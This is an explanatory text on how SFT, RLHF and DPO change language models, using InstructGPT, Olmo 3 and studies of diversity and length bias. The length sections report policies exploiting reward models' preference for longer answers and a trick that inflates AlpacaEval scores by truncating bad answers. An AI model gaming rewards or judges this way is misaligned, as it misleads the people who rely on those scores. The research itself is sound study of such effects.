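The best-known factuality result from InstructGPT concerns tasks such as summarization, where the answer should use only information from the text the user supplies. GPT-3 made something up in 41% of its answers and InstructGPT in 21%. The charts OpenAI published with the announcement give 41.4% for GPT-3, 17.2% for InstructGPT and 7.8% for the SFT model. At either 17% or 21%, InstructGPT made things up more than twice as often as the SFT model.

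Most of the improvement came from imitation, and preference training reversed part of it. Labelers still preferred InstructGPT's answers overall, so whatever else they liked must have outweighed any penalty they gave for inventions. The SFT model may also have invented less because it wrote less. In a separate toxicity test, it was the least toxic model but also the least preferred, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that its replies were very short or degenerate.

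Automatic tests of the 175B models show more of what each stage changed. In the table, "PPO" is RLHF alone, and "PPO-ptx" is the released InstructGPT recipe, which adds some pretraining to RLHF. Higher is better in every row except toxicity, which is an average score from an automatic classifier.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, no instruction | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.228 | 0.234 |
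| Toxicity, told to be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.196 |
| Toxicity, told to be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.427 | 0.400 |
| TruthfulQA, true | 28.4% | 51.5% | 75.5% | 71.2% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 25.1% | 27.1% | 75.2% | 68.9% |
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, reading with arithmetic | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
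| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation | 78.1% | 75.3% | 74.3% | 80.7% |

InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, no less toxic when the prompt gave no instruction about tone, and far more toxic when the prompt asked for offensive language. Preference training had made the model better at following instructions, including harmful ones, because labelers had put helpfulness to the user first when they ranked answers.

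On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, the SFT model gave true answers almost twice as often as GPT-3, but its share of answers that were both true and informative was only two points higher. It had mostly learned to avoid falsehoods by saying little. Nearly all of the PPO model's true answers were also informative. Preference training helped with popular myths but made the model worse at keeping to a supplied document, and a single "truthfulness" score would have hidden one of these effects.

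The lower rows show what Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax", a loss of ability on academic tasks. On SQuADv2 and translation, PPO caused most of the loss. On DROP, SFT caused most of it, but the SFT loss disappeared when the prompt contained worked examples. With examples, GPT-3 scored 35.3 and the SFT model 35.9, while the PPO model scored only 27.8. The SFT model could evidently still do the task once it saw what kind of answer to give. The PPO model may have lost some of the ability itself, since a few examples didn't restore its score.

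To reduce the tax, the team added a term for ordinary next-token prediction to the RLHF objective:

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

The pretraining term rewards the model for predicting text $z$ from the original pretraining data, and $\gamma$, which the team set to 27.8, controls the weight of this reward. Adding the term recovered most of the performance lost on SQuADv2 and translation and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, with little change in labelers' preferences. With worked examples, the SQuADv2 score recovered fully, to 69.9 against GPT-3's 69.8. Scores on DROP and translation stayed below GPT-3's.

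A stronger KL penalty worked less well than adding pretraining data. When the team raised $\beta$ to 100 times its usual value in tests on the 1.3B model, the performance losses remained and the reward fell sharply. This is probably because the KL penalty compares the two models only on answers to the RLHF prompts, which were customer requests. It does not directly limit how the model changes on other kinds of text, many of which the pretraining data covers.

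### Later results, from 2023 to Olmo 3.1

Preference training doesn't always add as much as it did for InstructGPT. In the 2023 comparison described earlier, the RLHF model beat its own SFT model 59% of the time on helpfulness and 93% of the time on harmlessness, excluding ties. InstructGPT's 73.4% came from different prompts and raters, so the gap between the two helpfulness figures may not mean much. But *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* gives two reasons to expect the gains to vary. The quality of the reward model limits how good the final model can become, and PPO is so sensitive to its settings that training often fails. The team tracked answer length, KL divergence and the model's uncertainty about its own text during training, because these revealed instability better than the reward did.

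The 2025 Olmo 3 reports give scores for a much stronger model family after each training stage, the last of which is reinforcement learning. AlpacaEval in the table below is a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for differences in answer length. MMLU and GPQA are multiple-choice exams, PopQA tests recall of facts from memory, and AIME is a mathematics competition. IFEval and IFBench test whether answers follow exact constraints.

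| Test | 32B SFT | 32B DPO | 32B final | 7B SFT | 7B DPO | 7B final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| MMLU | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 | 67.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| PopQA | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 |
| GPQA | 41.3 | 47.9 | 48.6 | 30.0 | 37.9 | 40.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 | 7.2 | 20.4 | 32.5 |
| IFEval | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
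| IFBench | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 | 27.4 | 29.3 | 32.3 |
| SimpleQA, with search tools | 82.3 | 85.3 | 84.7 | 74.2 | 79.8 | 79.3 |

DPO raised Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct's judged win rate by 27.5 points, but its MMLU score by only 2.9 and its PopQA score by 4.8. Users would probably notice a large improvement in the answers, even though the model could recall only slightly more facts. The final stage more than doubled the 32B model's AIME score but lowered its win rate by 9.9 points and erased most of its PopQA gain. The 7B model finished with a lower PopQA score than it had after SFT.

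SimpleQA is also a factual test, but here it is a poor measure of the model's memory because Ettinger and colleagues let the models search the web and read pages. The 7B Instruct model answered 3.3% of the questions correctly without those tools and 79.2% with them. The changes between stages therefore mostly reflect how well each checkpoint uses a search engine.

The comparison leaves out the base model, so we can't tell from it what imitation contributed. The team also began the Instruct models' SFT from a model they had already fine-tuned on long worked reasoning, so the SFT scores include some gains from that earlier training. In a test on an intermediate 7B model, starting this way raised the average on ten benchmarks from 44.5 to 47.8.

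The balance of rewards may explain why reinforcement learning lowered the Instruct models' win rate. The rewards came from checked maths answers, code tests and exact constraints, with a model judge scoring only the general chat prompts. In a separate experiment, Ettinger and colleagues trained a 7B reasoning model on constraints alone, and its AlpacaEval score fell as its IFEval score rose. Adding the other kinds of prompts, including chat, prevented the fall. The win rate of the 7B Think model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, rose slightly in the final stage, from 50.6 to 52.1, so reinforcement learning does not inevitably lower the win rate.

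### Why a contrast can teach what an example cannot

In the Olmo 3 experiment mentioned earlier, more imitation training (SFT) on a set of chosen answers lowered a 7B Think checkpoint's average score, while preference training (DPO), which contrasted the same answers with much worse ones, raised it. The team calls this delta learning because the model learns from the difference (delta) between two answers.

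Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen answers, averaged 83.2 on the same benchmarks, well above the model that was getting worse by copying them. Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected answers, averaged 35.1. Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that the chosen answers were weaker than the demonstrations the model had already learned from, so copying them made the model worse.

A simplified model shows how this can happen. Suppose a language model gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{\theta \cdot f(x,y)}$, where $f(x,y)$ lists features of the answer, such as whether it checks its arithmetic. An SFT step then changes the weights in the direction

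$$f(x,y_c)-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[f(x,y)\big]$$

which is the difference between the demonstrated answer and what the model already does on average. In a DPO step the average cancels, and the direction is

$$f(x,y_c)-f(x,y_r)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model checks its arithmetic in 70% of its answers, and that 60% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones include such a check. On average, SFT on the chosen answers makes checking less common, because 60 is less than 70, while DPO makes it more common, because 60 is more than 20. DPO can therefore help even when the chosen answers are no better than the model's own, as long as they are better than the rejected answers in the right ways. Real networks don't have a fixed list of features, so this explains the direction of the result but can't predict its size.

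More SFT lowered all ten benchmark scores, including a fall from 67.0 to 55.1 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. DPO raised seven, with the largest gains in competition maths and code, but lowered MMLU, IFEval and a set of reasoning puzzles called BigBenchHard. A strong model and a weak one differ far more on hard maths than on simple formatting instructions, which both can often follow, so contrasting them in DPO may teach little about formatting.

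Improving the preferred answers doesn't necessarily improve preference data either. When the team updated their older recipe with a stronger judge and more capable models to write the answers, the average for a 7B Instruct checkpoint barely changed, going from 55.5 to 55.4. They suspected that both answers in a typical pair were now good, which left little to learn from. Including answers from weak models raised the average to 56.3, and always rejecting the worst answer raised it to 57.4. Combining these pairs with the Qwen pairs brought it to 60.4.

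On AlpacaEval, which measures judged helpfulness, the modernised recipe raised the win rate from 35.2 to 47.5 before the team made any rejected answer worse. The best combination reached only 49.8. A large contrast between chosen and rejected answers therefore mattered mostly for the other benchmarks, while good chosen answers and a strong judge were nearly enough to score well with another judge. AlpacaEval results stopped improving after about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on one of the maths tests were still rising.

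A model trained with DPO learns from every consistent difference between the two answers, including differences that nobody intended to teach. For instance, large models tend to write more than small ones, so the model learns to write longer answers unless developers correct for it. Raters' tastes can also teach unintended habits. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it hedged because they had told labelers to reward humility about uncertain claims.

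### How well the gains carry over to new prompts

An assistant gets many requests unlike those in its training data. Over 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English, yet the model wrote a French story about a time-travelling frog when asked for one in French. GPT-3 replied to the same prompt with more story prompts. However, InstructGPT answered the Swedish version of the request mostly in English. These examples are hand-picked, and comparing InstructGPT with GPT-3 doesn't show whether SFT or RLHF caused the difference.

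*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compares SFT and RLHF versions of two base models, trained to summarise text and to follow instructions. It also tests best-of-N selection by a reward model. The evaluation used both prompts like those in training and different kinds of prompts. For example, a summariser trained on Reddit posts had to summarise news articles. RLHF generalised better than SFT, and its advantage grew as the test prompts became less like the training prompts.

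One plausible reason RLHF generalises better than SFT is that the model is trained on its own answers. During SFT, it learns to continue human-written answers, so it is never trained on what follows from its own mistakes. During RLHF, it writes complete answers and gets a score for each, so it can learn to avoid errors that no demonstration contains. The later comparison by Janiak and colleagues found a similar overall advantage for preference training, but most of it came from safety, and PPO did no better than SFT on factuality with unfamiliar prompts. Better generalisation on average may therefore not hold for each quality.

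The Olmo 3 models provide newer evidence on how well models follow exact instructions. IFEval contains kinds of constraints that the models were trained on during reinforcement learning, while the team kept IFBench's test constraints out of training. DPO left the 32B model's IFEval score almost unchanged but raised its IFBench score by 6.6 points, and reinforcement learning added another 3.4. Preference training therefore helped with new constraints, but the final model still scored only 39.7 on IFBench, compared with 88.8 on IFEval. IFBench may be harder, but a gap of almost 50 points suggests that a high score on familiar constraints is a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar ones.

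### The cost in variety

Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF models generalised better than SFT models, but that their answers were much more alike when several were sampled for the same prompt. On some measures, their answers to different prompts were also more alike, which suggests that the RLHF models used a common style across prompts.

The formula for the ideal RLHF model explains why this can happen. Take two answers that the reference model considers equally likely, with rewards that differ by 0.2. According to the Bradley-Terry model, people prefer the better one only 55% of the time, which is close to indifference. The ideal RLHF model, however, multiplies the odds by $e^{0.2/\beta}$:

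| KL penalty $\beta$ | Odds of writing the slightly better answer | Its share of the two answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.02, as in InstructGPT | about 22,000 to 1 | over 99.99% |

The model keeps both answers in the proportion that people would choose them only when $\beta = 1$. Smaller penalties turn a slight preference into near certainty. Real training stops long before it reaches the theoretical optimum, so actual models lose less variety than the table implies. But the table shows why a KL penalty, which people often describe as a safeguard for variety, may protect very little of it. The Olmo 3 team left the penalty out of their reinforcement learning.

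SFT, like preference training, affects the variety of a model's output. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, a 2024 workshop paper, measured the spread of a model's next-token predictions and the variety of its full answers. SFT and reward-based training affected the two in different ways. A model's next-token predictions can be more spread out while it still keeps writing the same story, so studies that measure different things may reach different conclusions about the same model.

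There is also the question of whether the lost variety was worth having. Random text is extremely varied, and useless. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore counted variety only among answers that were good enough to use. They gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks, each of which described the input but left the model to decide what the program should do. A program counted as valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something. Two programs counted as the same if they produced identical outputs. One of their scores is

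$$\text{effective diversity}=\frac{\text{number of different valid programs}}{\text{number of programs written}}$$

Shypula and colleagues found that preference-trained models' valid programs were less varied than those of base or SFT models, but that these models wrote so many more valid programs that they still produced more different usable ones. In an invented example, a base model writes 100 programs, of which 20 run and all 20 do different things, so it scores 0.20. A preference-trained model writes 100 programs, of which 80 run and 50 do different things, so it scores 0.50, even though its working programs repeat each other more often. Programs from models trained with reinforcement learning were also more alike in wording and structure, but not less varied in what they did.

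The researchers found a similar overall advantage on 100 creative writing prompts, where preference-trained models also used more varied wording. This evidence is weaker because GPT-4.1 mini judged both the quality of the stories and how similar they were. A pair's score is its two quality ratings multiplied by the stories' dissimilarity. Two stories rated 0.9 for quality with a similarity of 0.7 score 0.24, while two rated 0.5 with a similarity of 0.5 score 0.13. The better pair scores higher even though its stories are more alike. That may suit someone who wants a usable plot, but it means a gain in quality can appear as a gain in variety.

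The programming results have a similar weakness. Besides the simple share above, Shypula and colleagues used a score that compares programs in pairs and counts a working program and a broken one as different. A model that wrote 50 identical working programs and 50 broken ones would score about 0.5, while one that wrote 100 identical working programs would score 0. The models also don't all come from one pipeline. For Llama 2, the SFT and DPO models come from the Tülu 2 series, but the RLHF model is Meta's Llama-2-chat. The Llama 3.1 comparison is cleaner because it includes Tülu 3 checkpoints from successive stages.

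The Olmo 3 experiments support the broader point without relying on a judge of similarity. After DPO, the 7B Think model's predictions had lower entropy, meaning its probability was spread over fewer continuations. Yet given up to 32 attempts per AIME problem, it solved more problems at least once than the SFT model did. If DPO had only made the model repeat the solutions it already produced most often, the SFT model should have caught up as the number of attempts grew. Reinforcement learning also reached a higher final average when it started from the DPO model (74.1) than from the SFT model (71.9), though each figure comes from a single run.

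Maths problems have one right answer, so this evidence doesn't cover questions on which people reasonably disagree. On those questions, even an excellent answer can be a problem if everyone receives the same one. Shypula and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people wrote less varied essays with help from an RLHF model than with help from a base model. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) extends the concern to steerability, or how well a prompt can move a model from its default view to another perspective.

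*The Price of Format* (2025) links the collapse in variety to formatting, and *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) links it to excessive training on verifiable rewards. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) proposes rewarding variety and quality together. Ordinary RLHF does not reward variety. Labelers rank several answers to each prompt only by quality, and the reward model learns from those rankings to score each answer separately.

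## Response length and its effect on ratings

Preference training usually makes a model's answers longer, and people and model judges often prefer longer answers. Part of a preference-trained model's higher win rate may therefore come from length. Whether that part is a real improvement depends on the content of the extra text.

### How answers grow longer

The process starts with the preference data, which slightly favor longer answers. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that the preferred answer was the longer one in 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of cases in three datasets. The share was 58% in the test pairs that *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) took from a dialogue collection by the AI company Anthropic. Longer answers may deserve some of this preference because they are more complete.

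A reward model can turn a slight preference for longer answers into a strong one, because length is much easier to learn than accuracy or relevance. Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently their reward models distinguished the two answers in each training pair, and found that on most pairs the models barely could. When the models were confident, they usually favoured the longer answer, and most of their confident mistakes were on pairs in which the shorter answer was labelled as better. When a reward model scored eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length ranged from 0.55 to 0.72, depending on the dataset.

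Later reward models also score longer answers higher. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) gave ten common reward models concise, ordinary and detailed versions of GPT-4 answers. All ten gave the detailed versions the highest average score and the concise versions the lowest. This alone doesn't prove a bias, since the detailed answers may have been better. Zhao, Cai and colleagues found that reward climbs steeply with length among short answers, levels off among long ones and sometimes dips slightly for the longest. A fixed penalty per word therefore can't cancel the bias at every length.

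Reinforcement learning then amplifies whatever the reward model has learned. The formula for the ideal RLHF model shows by how much. Suppose the reference model's answer lengths follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and that each extra token adds $a$ to the reward. Multiplying this curve by $e^{r/\beta}$ gives another bell curve of the same width, with its mean at

$$\mu' = \mu + \frac{a\,s^2}{\beta}$$

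In an invented example, answer length has a mean of 100 tokens and a standard deviation of 40, and each token adds 0.005 points of reward. An answer that is 40 tokens longer than another then scores 0.2 higher, so people would choose it only 55% of the time. With $\beta = 0.04$, the value Singhal and colleagues normally used, the ideal model's average length is $100 + 0.005 \times 1600 / 0.04 = 300$ tokens, so a preference that is hard to notice in any one pair triples the length. With $\beta = 0.12$, the average is 167. Actual increases are smaller because real training stops short of the ideal and developers cap answer length. DPO has the same ideal model, so it has the same problem.

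### How much of the reward gain came from length

Singhal and colleagues measured the effect on three preference datasets. For each, they took a public SFT version of Llama-7B, trained a reward model on the dataset and ran PPO. WebGPT contains human comparisons of long answers to general questions. Stack contains technical questions from StackExchange, where the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. RLCD contains conversations in which a model wrote both answers, with instructions that made one better than the other.

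One study sorted the answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward of SFT and PPO answers within each bin. If PPO had only made answers longer, the average reward within each bin would not rise. Averaging the gains over all bins and dividing by the total gain gives the share of the gain that length does not explain.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | 19,600 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
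| Average tokens, SFT | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens, PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Share of gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| The same share with a stronger KL penalty | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of PPO's reward gain came from longer answers. The estimate that 2.0% came from other changes is uncertain because few SFT and PPO answers were similar in length. In a repeat run with three times the KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, length still explained about 85% of a much smaller gain. On Stack, the SFT answers were already close to the length limit, so PPO had to raise reward in other ways.

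These shares describe the reward model's scores, which are not the same as quality. The method also attributes the effect of anything that comes with extra length to length itself. If a 200-token answer scores higher than a 100-token one because it explains a second cause of the problem, the method counts the whole difference as a length effect.

### Training a model to hit a target length

The same team then replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

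$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward reaches its maximum of 1 when the answer is exactly the target length $L$. With the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, an answer of 78 tokens gets 0.5, regardless of its content. As a simpler comparison, the team sampled eight SFT answers to each prompt and kept the longest. The table shows each method's win rate against ordinary SFT answers and its average answer length in tokens. Twelve simulated annotators built on OpenAI models compared answers to 500 prompts in each setting.

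| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| The same, without a KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

Training on length alone reproduced almost all of the improvement over SFT. On WebGPT, however, the length-trained model won 56% of comparisons with answers averaging 118 tokens, while the longest SFT answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48%, so the judges were not simply rewarding length. Removing the KL penalty made answers longer but less popular with the judges on both WebGPT and RLCD.

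Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty makes the model add useful text. Repetition is unlikely under the SFT model, so lengthening an answer that way incurs a larger penalty than adding a plausible explanation. If they are right, the length-trained model wrote more descriptive answers, and its win rate partly reflects that improvement. Either way, the learned reward models contributed very little that a word count could not. The experiment used 7-billion-parameter models and open preference data from 2023, so larger reward models with better data may contribute more.

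### Which countermeasures worked

Four of the countermeasures changed the PPO stage. Rescaling the rewards to keep them stable during training cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 128, and the model still won 49% of comparisons with standard PPO. On Stack and RLCD, it won only 46% and 41%. Tripling the KL penalty lowered the win rate to between 43% and 45% in all three settings. Discarding overlong answers worked only on WebGPT. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward worked only on RLCD, where the model won 44% of comparisons with standard PPO. In the other settings, these last two methods stopped the reward from rising. Every successful run still produced longer answers than SFT.

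Changing the preference data had larger effects, both good and bad. The team balanced each dataset by removing pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack, the resulting model wrote 148 tokens per answer, compared with the SFT model's 203, and beat standard PPO 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. On RLCD, the balanced reward model's scores still correlated with length at 0.62, down from 0.67 before balancing.

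Adding pairs in which the "rejected" text was a good answer to a different question also taught the reward model to check relevance, which can't be judged from length. The reward model's correlation with length fell in every setting, with no loss of accuracy. The language model trained with it beat standard PPO on Stack (58%), roughly tied with it on WebGPT (49%) and lost on RLCD (44%), and none of the other methods worked in every setting either.

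Work from 2026 suggests that length bias is still hard to remove cleanly. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias shifts training towards other superficial features that also predict preference. It cites a 2025 experiment in which two corrections for length lowered accuracy and more than doubled failures on prompts where annotators wanted the longer answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests a correction that removes length information from a reward model's internal representation. On a benchmark unlike the data used to build the correction, one 8-billion-parameter model's correlation with length rose from 0.37 to 0.44.

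### Length-controlled win rates

Evaluators can also adjust a model's score for length without changing the model. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the reference answers and is also the judge. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) reported that GPT-4 Turbo won 64.3% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when prompted to give as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when prompted to be concise.

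Their adjustment estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. They first fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For model $m$, reference model $b$ and prompt $x$, the predicted probability that the judge prefers $m$ is

$$\sigma\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b)}{s}\right)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

The first term, $\theta_m-\theta_b$, is the general difference in quality between the two models. In the second term, $z_m$ and $z_b$ are the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of their length differences, and $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function levels off, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 extra words matters less than going from 0 to 1,000. The last term accounts for the difficulty of the prompt, $\gamma_x$, which may affect the two models differently.

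Dubois and colleagues then set the length term to zero, keep everything else and average over the prompts:

$$\text{length-controlled win rate}=100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

Two models from the March 2024 leaderboard show the effect. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus averaged 1,388 characters per answer. A version of Mistral 7B that the company Snorkel trained with DPO averaged 2,616, using the best of 16 answers to each prompt. The reference answers averaged 2,049.

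| | Claude 3 Opus | Snorkel's Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from the reference length | −661 | +567 |
| Raw win rate | 29.0% | 34.9% |
| Log-odds of the raw win rate | −0.90 | −0.62 |
| Length-controlled win rate | 40.4% | 30.0% |
| Log-odds of the controlled win rate | −0.39 | −0.85 |
| Approximate effect of length | −0.51 | +0.22 |

The regression adds its terms on the log-odds scale, where a win rate $p$ becomes $\ln(p/(1-p))$. Subtracting the length-controlled log-odds from the raw log-odds gives a rough estimate of length's contribution, since the actual method averages over individual prompts. By this estimate, short answers lowered Claude's log-odds by about half a point, while long answers raised those of Snorkel's model by about a fifth of a point. Claude leads after the correction. Across the leaderboard, open models that had gone through RLHF dropped the most places.

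The correction also makes the score harder to manipulate. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% between the concise and detailed prompts. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers from anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Someone could still inflate a score by cutting off every bad answer after a few characters, since the regression would then attribute the losses to length. Doing this raised one GPT-4 score from 3.7% to 25.9%, but limiting the size of $\phi_{m,b}$ reduced the inflated score to 12.2%.

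Hu and colleagues object that the corrected score does not match human judgments. They asked human raters to compare GPT-4's ordinary answers with answers it wrote under three other prompts. The third prompt was an instruction to write relevant, logical and detailed answers.

| Prompt | Human win rate | Raw AlpacaEval | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
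| Relevant, logical and detailed | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The raw score is clearly the better predictor of which answer these people chose. The length-controlled score estimates which they would choose if the answers were equally long. All of these answers came from the same model, so a score near 50% is reasonable for comparing models rather than prompts. The length correction has a limitation with the concise prompt, however, because it restored much of the score those answers had lost, even though people rejected them almost nine times in ten, probably because they left out something useful.

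### What the extra words contain

The answers in Lin and colleagues' six-aspect comparison show that length alone doesn't produce a high score. The "plain examples" and "polished examples" rows come from base models whose prompts contained example answers.

| Model | Words per answer | Depth | Average of six ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B, bare template | 167 | 3.19 | 3.33 |
| Llama-2-70B, polished examples | 171 | 4.30 | 4.74 |
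| Llama-2-70B-chat (RLHF) | 258 | 4.28 | 4.67 |
| Llama-2-7B, bare template | 162 | 2.69 | 2.90 |
| Llama-2-7B, plain examples | 87 | 2.67 | 3.18 |
| Llama-2-7B, polished examples | 200 | 3.88 | 4.33 |
| Vicuna-7B (SFT) | 185 | 4.04 | 4.46 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat (RLHF) | 247 | 3.91 | 4.47 |

With polished examples, the 70B base model wrote four more words than with the bare template, but its average score rose by 1.41 points. The RLHF model wrote about 50% more and scored slightly lower, with no more depth. The 7B base model wrote nearly twice as much with the bare template as it did after plain examples, but its answers were just as shallow. Much of the extra text was probably repetition or unrelated questions.

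Among good answers from the same model, however, more words seem to add depth. When Lin and colleagues used eight polished examples instead of three, the 7B model's answers shrank from 200 to 179 words and their depth score fell from 3.88 to 3.68. Mistral-7B's answers shrank from 186 to 161 words, and their depth score fell from 4.18 to 4.05. This evidence is only suggestive, because the examples changed as well as the length.

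Training on long answers can also improve a model in ways that length doesn't explain. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 longest answers in Alpaca, a set of 52,000 machine-written examples, in *Long Is More for Alignment*. GPT-4 preferred this model to one trained on LIMA, a hand-picked set of 1,000 examples, by 46.3% to 28.3%, with the rest tied, even though LIMA's training answers were more than twice as long. People told to ignore length preferred the new model to one trained on all of Alpaca in 71.0% of 425 comparisons.

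Further tests held length roughly constant. The team stopped two rival models from ending their answers before 150 tokens, so that their answers were about as long as the new model's, and the judges still preferred the new model. That test is a little unfair because it forces a model to pad an answer it has already finished. A fairer test used prompts to equalise the length of answers from Mistral-7B models, and the model trained on long answers won again. Rewriting the 1,000 training answers for style and structure raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 3.16% to 6.00%, while the model's average answer got slightly shorter.

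Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues also doubled the maximum answer length. Their best Llama-2-7B model's average answer grew from 1,801 to 2,478 characters, but the model's win rate barely changed, from 7.88% to 7.83%. This is weak evidence that length has little effect on win rate, because a higher limit affects only answers that would have reached the old one, and many of those were probably running on without a natural end.

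Hu and colleagues tried to separate length from information. They describe an answer's quality as the sum of its desirability (such as whether it is correct, consistent and inoffensive) and its "information mass", which they measure with a form of entropy. When they pasted together three copies of the same GPT-4 answer, tripling the length without adding information, the win rate fell below 50%. Long answers full of unrelated detail also lost. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones.

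These results are good evidence that GPT-4 doesn't judge answers by length alone. The theory behind them is weaker, because information mass rises with word count in ordinary answers and includes unrelated facts, so it doesn't measure whether a reader needed the extra text. In one example, where the prompt asked only whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 preferred an answer of nearly 600 words, and people preferred a shorter one.

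To control for length, Hu and colleagues wrote five sets of reference answers, the shortest under 200 words each and the longest 800 to 1,000, and compared each test answer with a reference answer in the same length range. They then tested the Tülu 2 models before and after DPO.

| Model size | Average words, SFT and DPO | Win rate against ordinary references | Win rate against length-matched references |
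|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 204 → 283 | 3.6% → 8.3% | 5.8% → 9.0% |
| 13B | 193 → 277 | 4.4% → 10.8% | 8.1% → 13.2% |
| 70B | 184 → 267 | 7.3% → 15.7% | 10.9% → 17.9% |

When the references matched the answers in length, DPO kept between 68% and 84% of its gain in percentage points. These figures overstate the remaining gain, because the matched references were shorter and easier to beat, so all the win rates started higher. DPO multiplied the 7B model's odds of winning by 2.4 against the ordinary references and by 1.6 against the matched ones. On the log-odds scale, between half and two-thirds of the gain remained at the three model sizes. This is much more than Singhal and colleagues found on WebGPT, but their figure was for a reward model's scores, and the data and training methods also differed.

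### Length bias in newer judges

Model judges may have become less sensitive to response length since 2023. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 of them on MT-Bench, a set of conversations with follow-up questions. All had a verbosity bias below 0.011 on the paper's scale, and 17 were below 0.005. Studies of 2023-era judges had found effects about ten times as large. The test used only one set of judging instructions and one way of measuring length differences, so according to the paper, the bias could return on other tasks.

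*Judging the Judges* (2026) found larger differences between judges. Most preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. To separate a preference for length from one for completeness, the study tested both padded answers and answers with the end cut off. Claude and GPT-4o marked down padding but rewarded complete answers. Llama and two other judges favoured the longer text both times. Two leaderboards can therefore rank the same models differently just because they use different judges.

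### How recent pipelines limit length

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues dealt with length mainly through the preference data. The chosen answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of their GPT-judged pairs, and at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the pairs that contrasted a large model with a small one. For chat and multi-turn conversations, they kept only pairs whose answers differed by no more than 100 tokens. They did not apply this limit to the other subsets, such as maths, where long working can help.

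To choose the limit, the team trained models on datasets with different cutoffs and picked the best checkpoint at each cutoff. They then compared performance against answer length and tried the models by hand. The shorter-answering model did worse on maths benchmarks such as AIME and MATH, but the people who tried it almost always preferred it, so the team accepted the lower scores.

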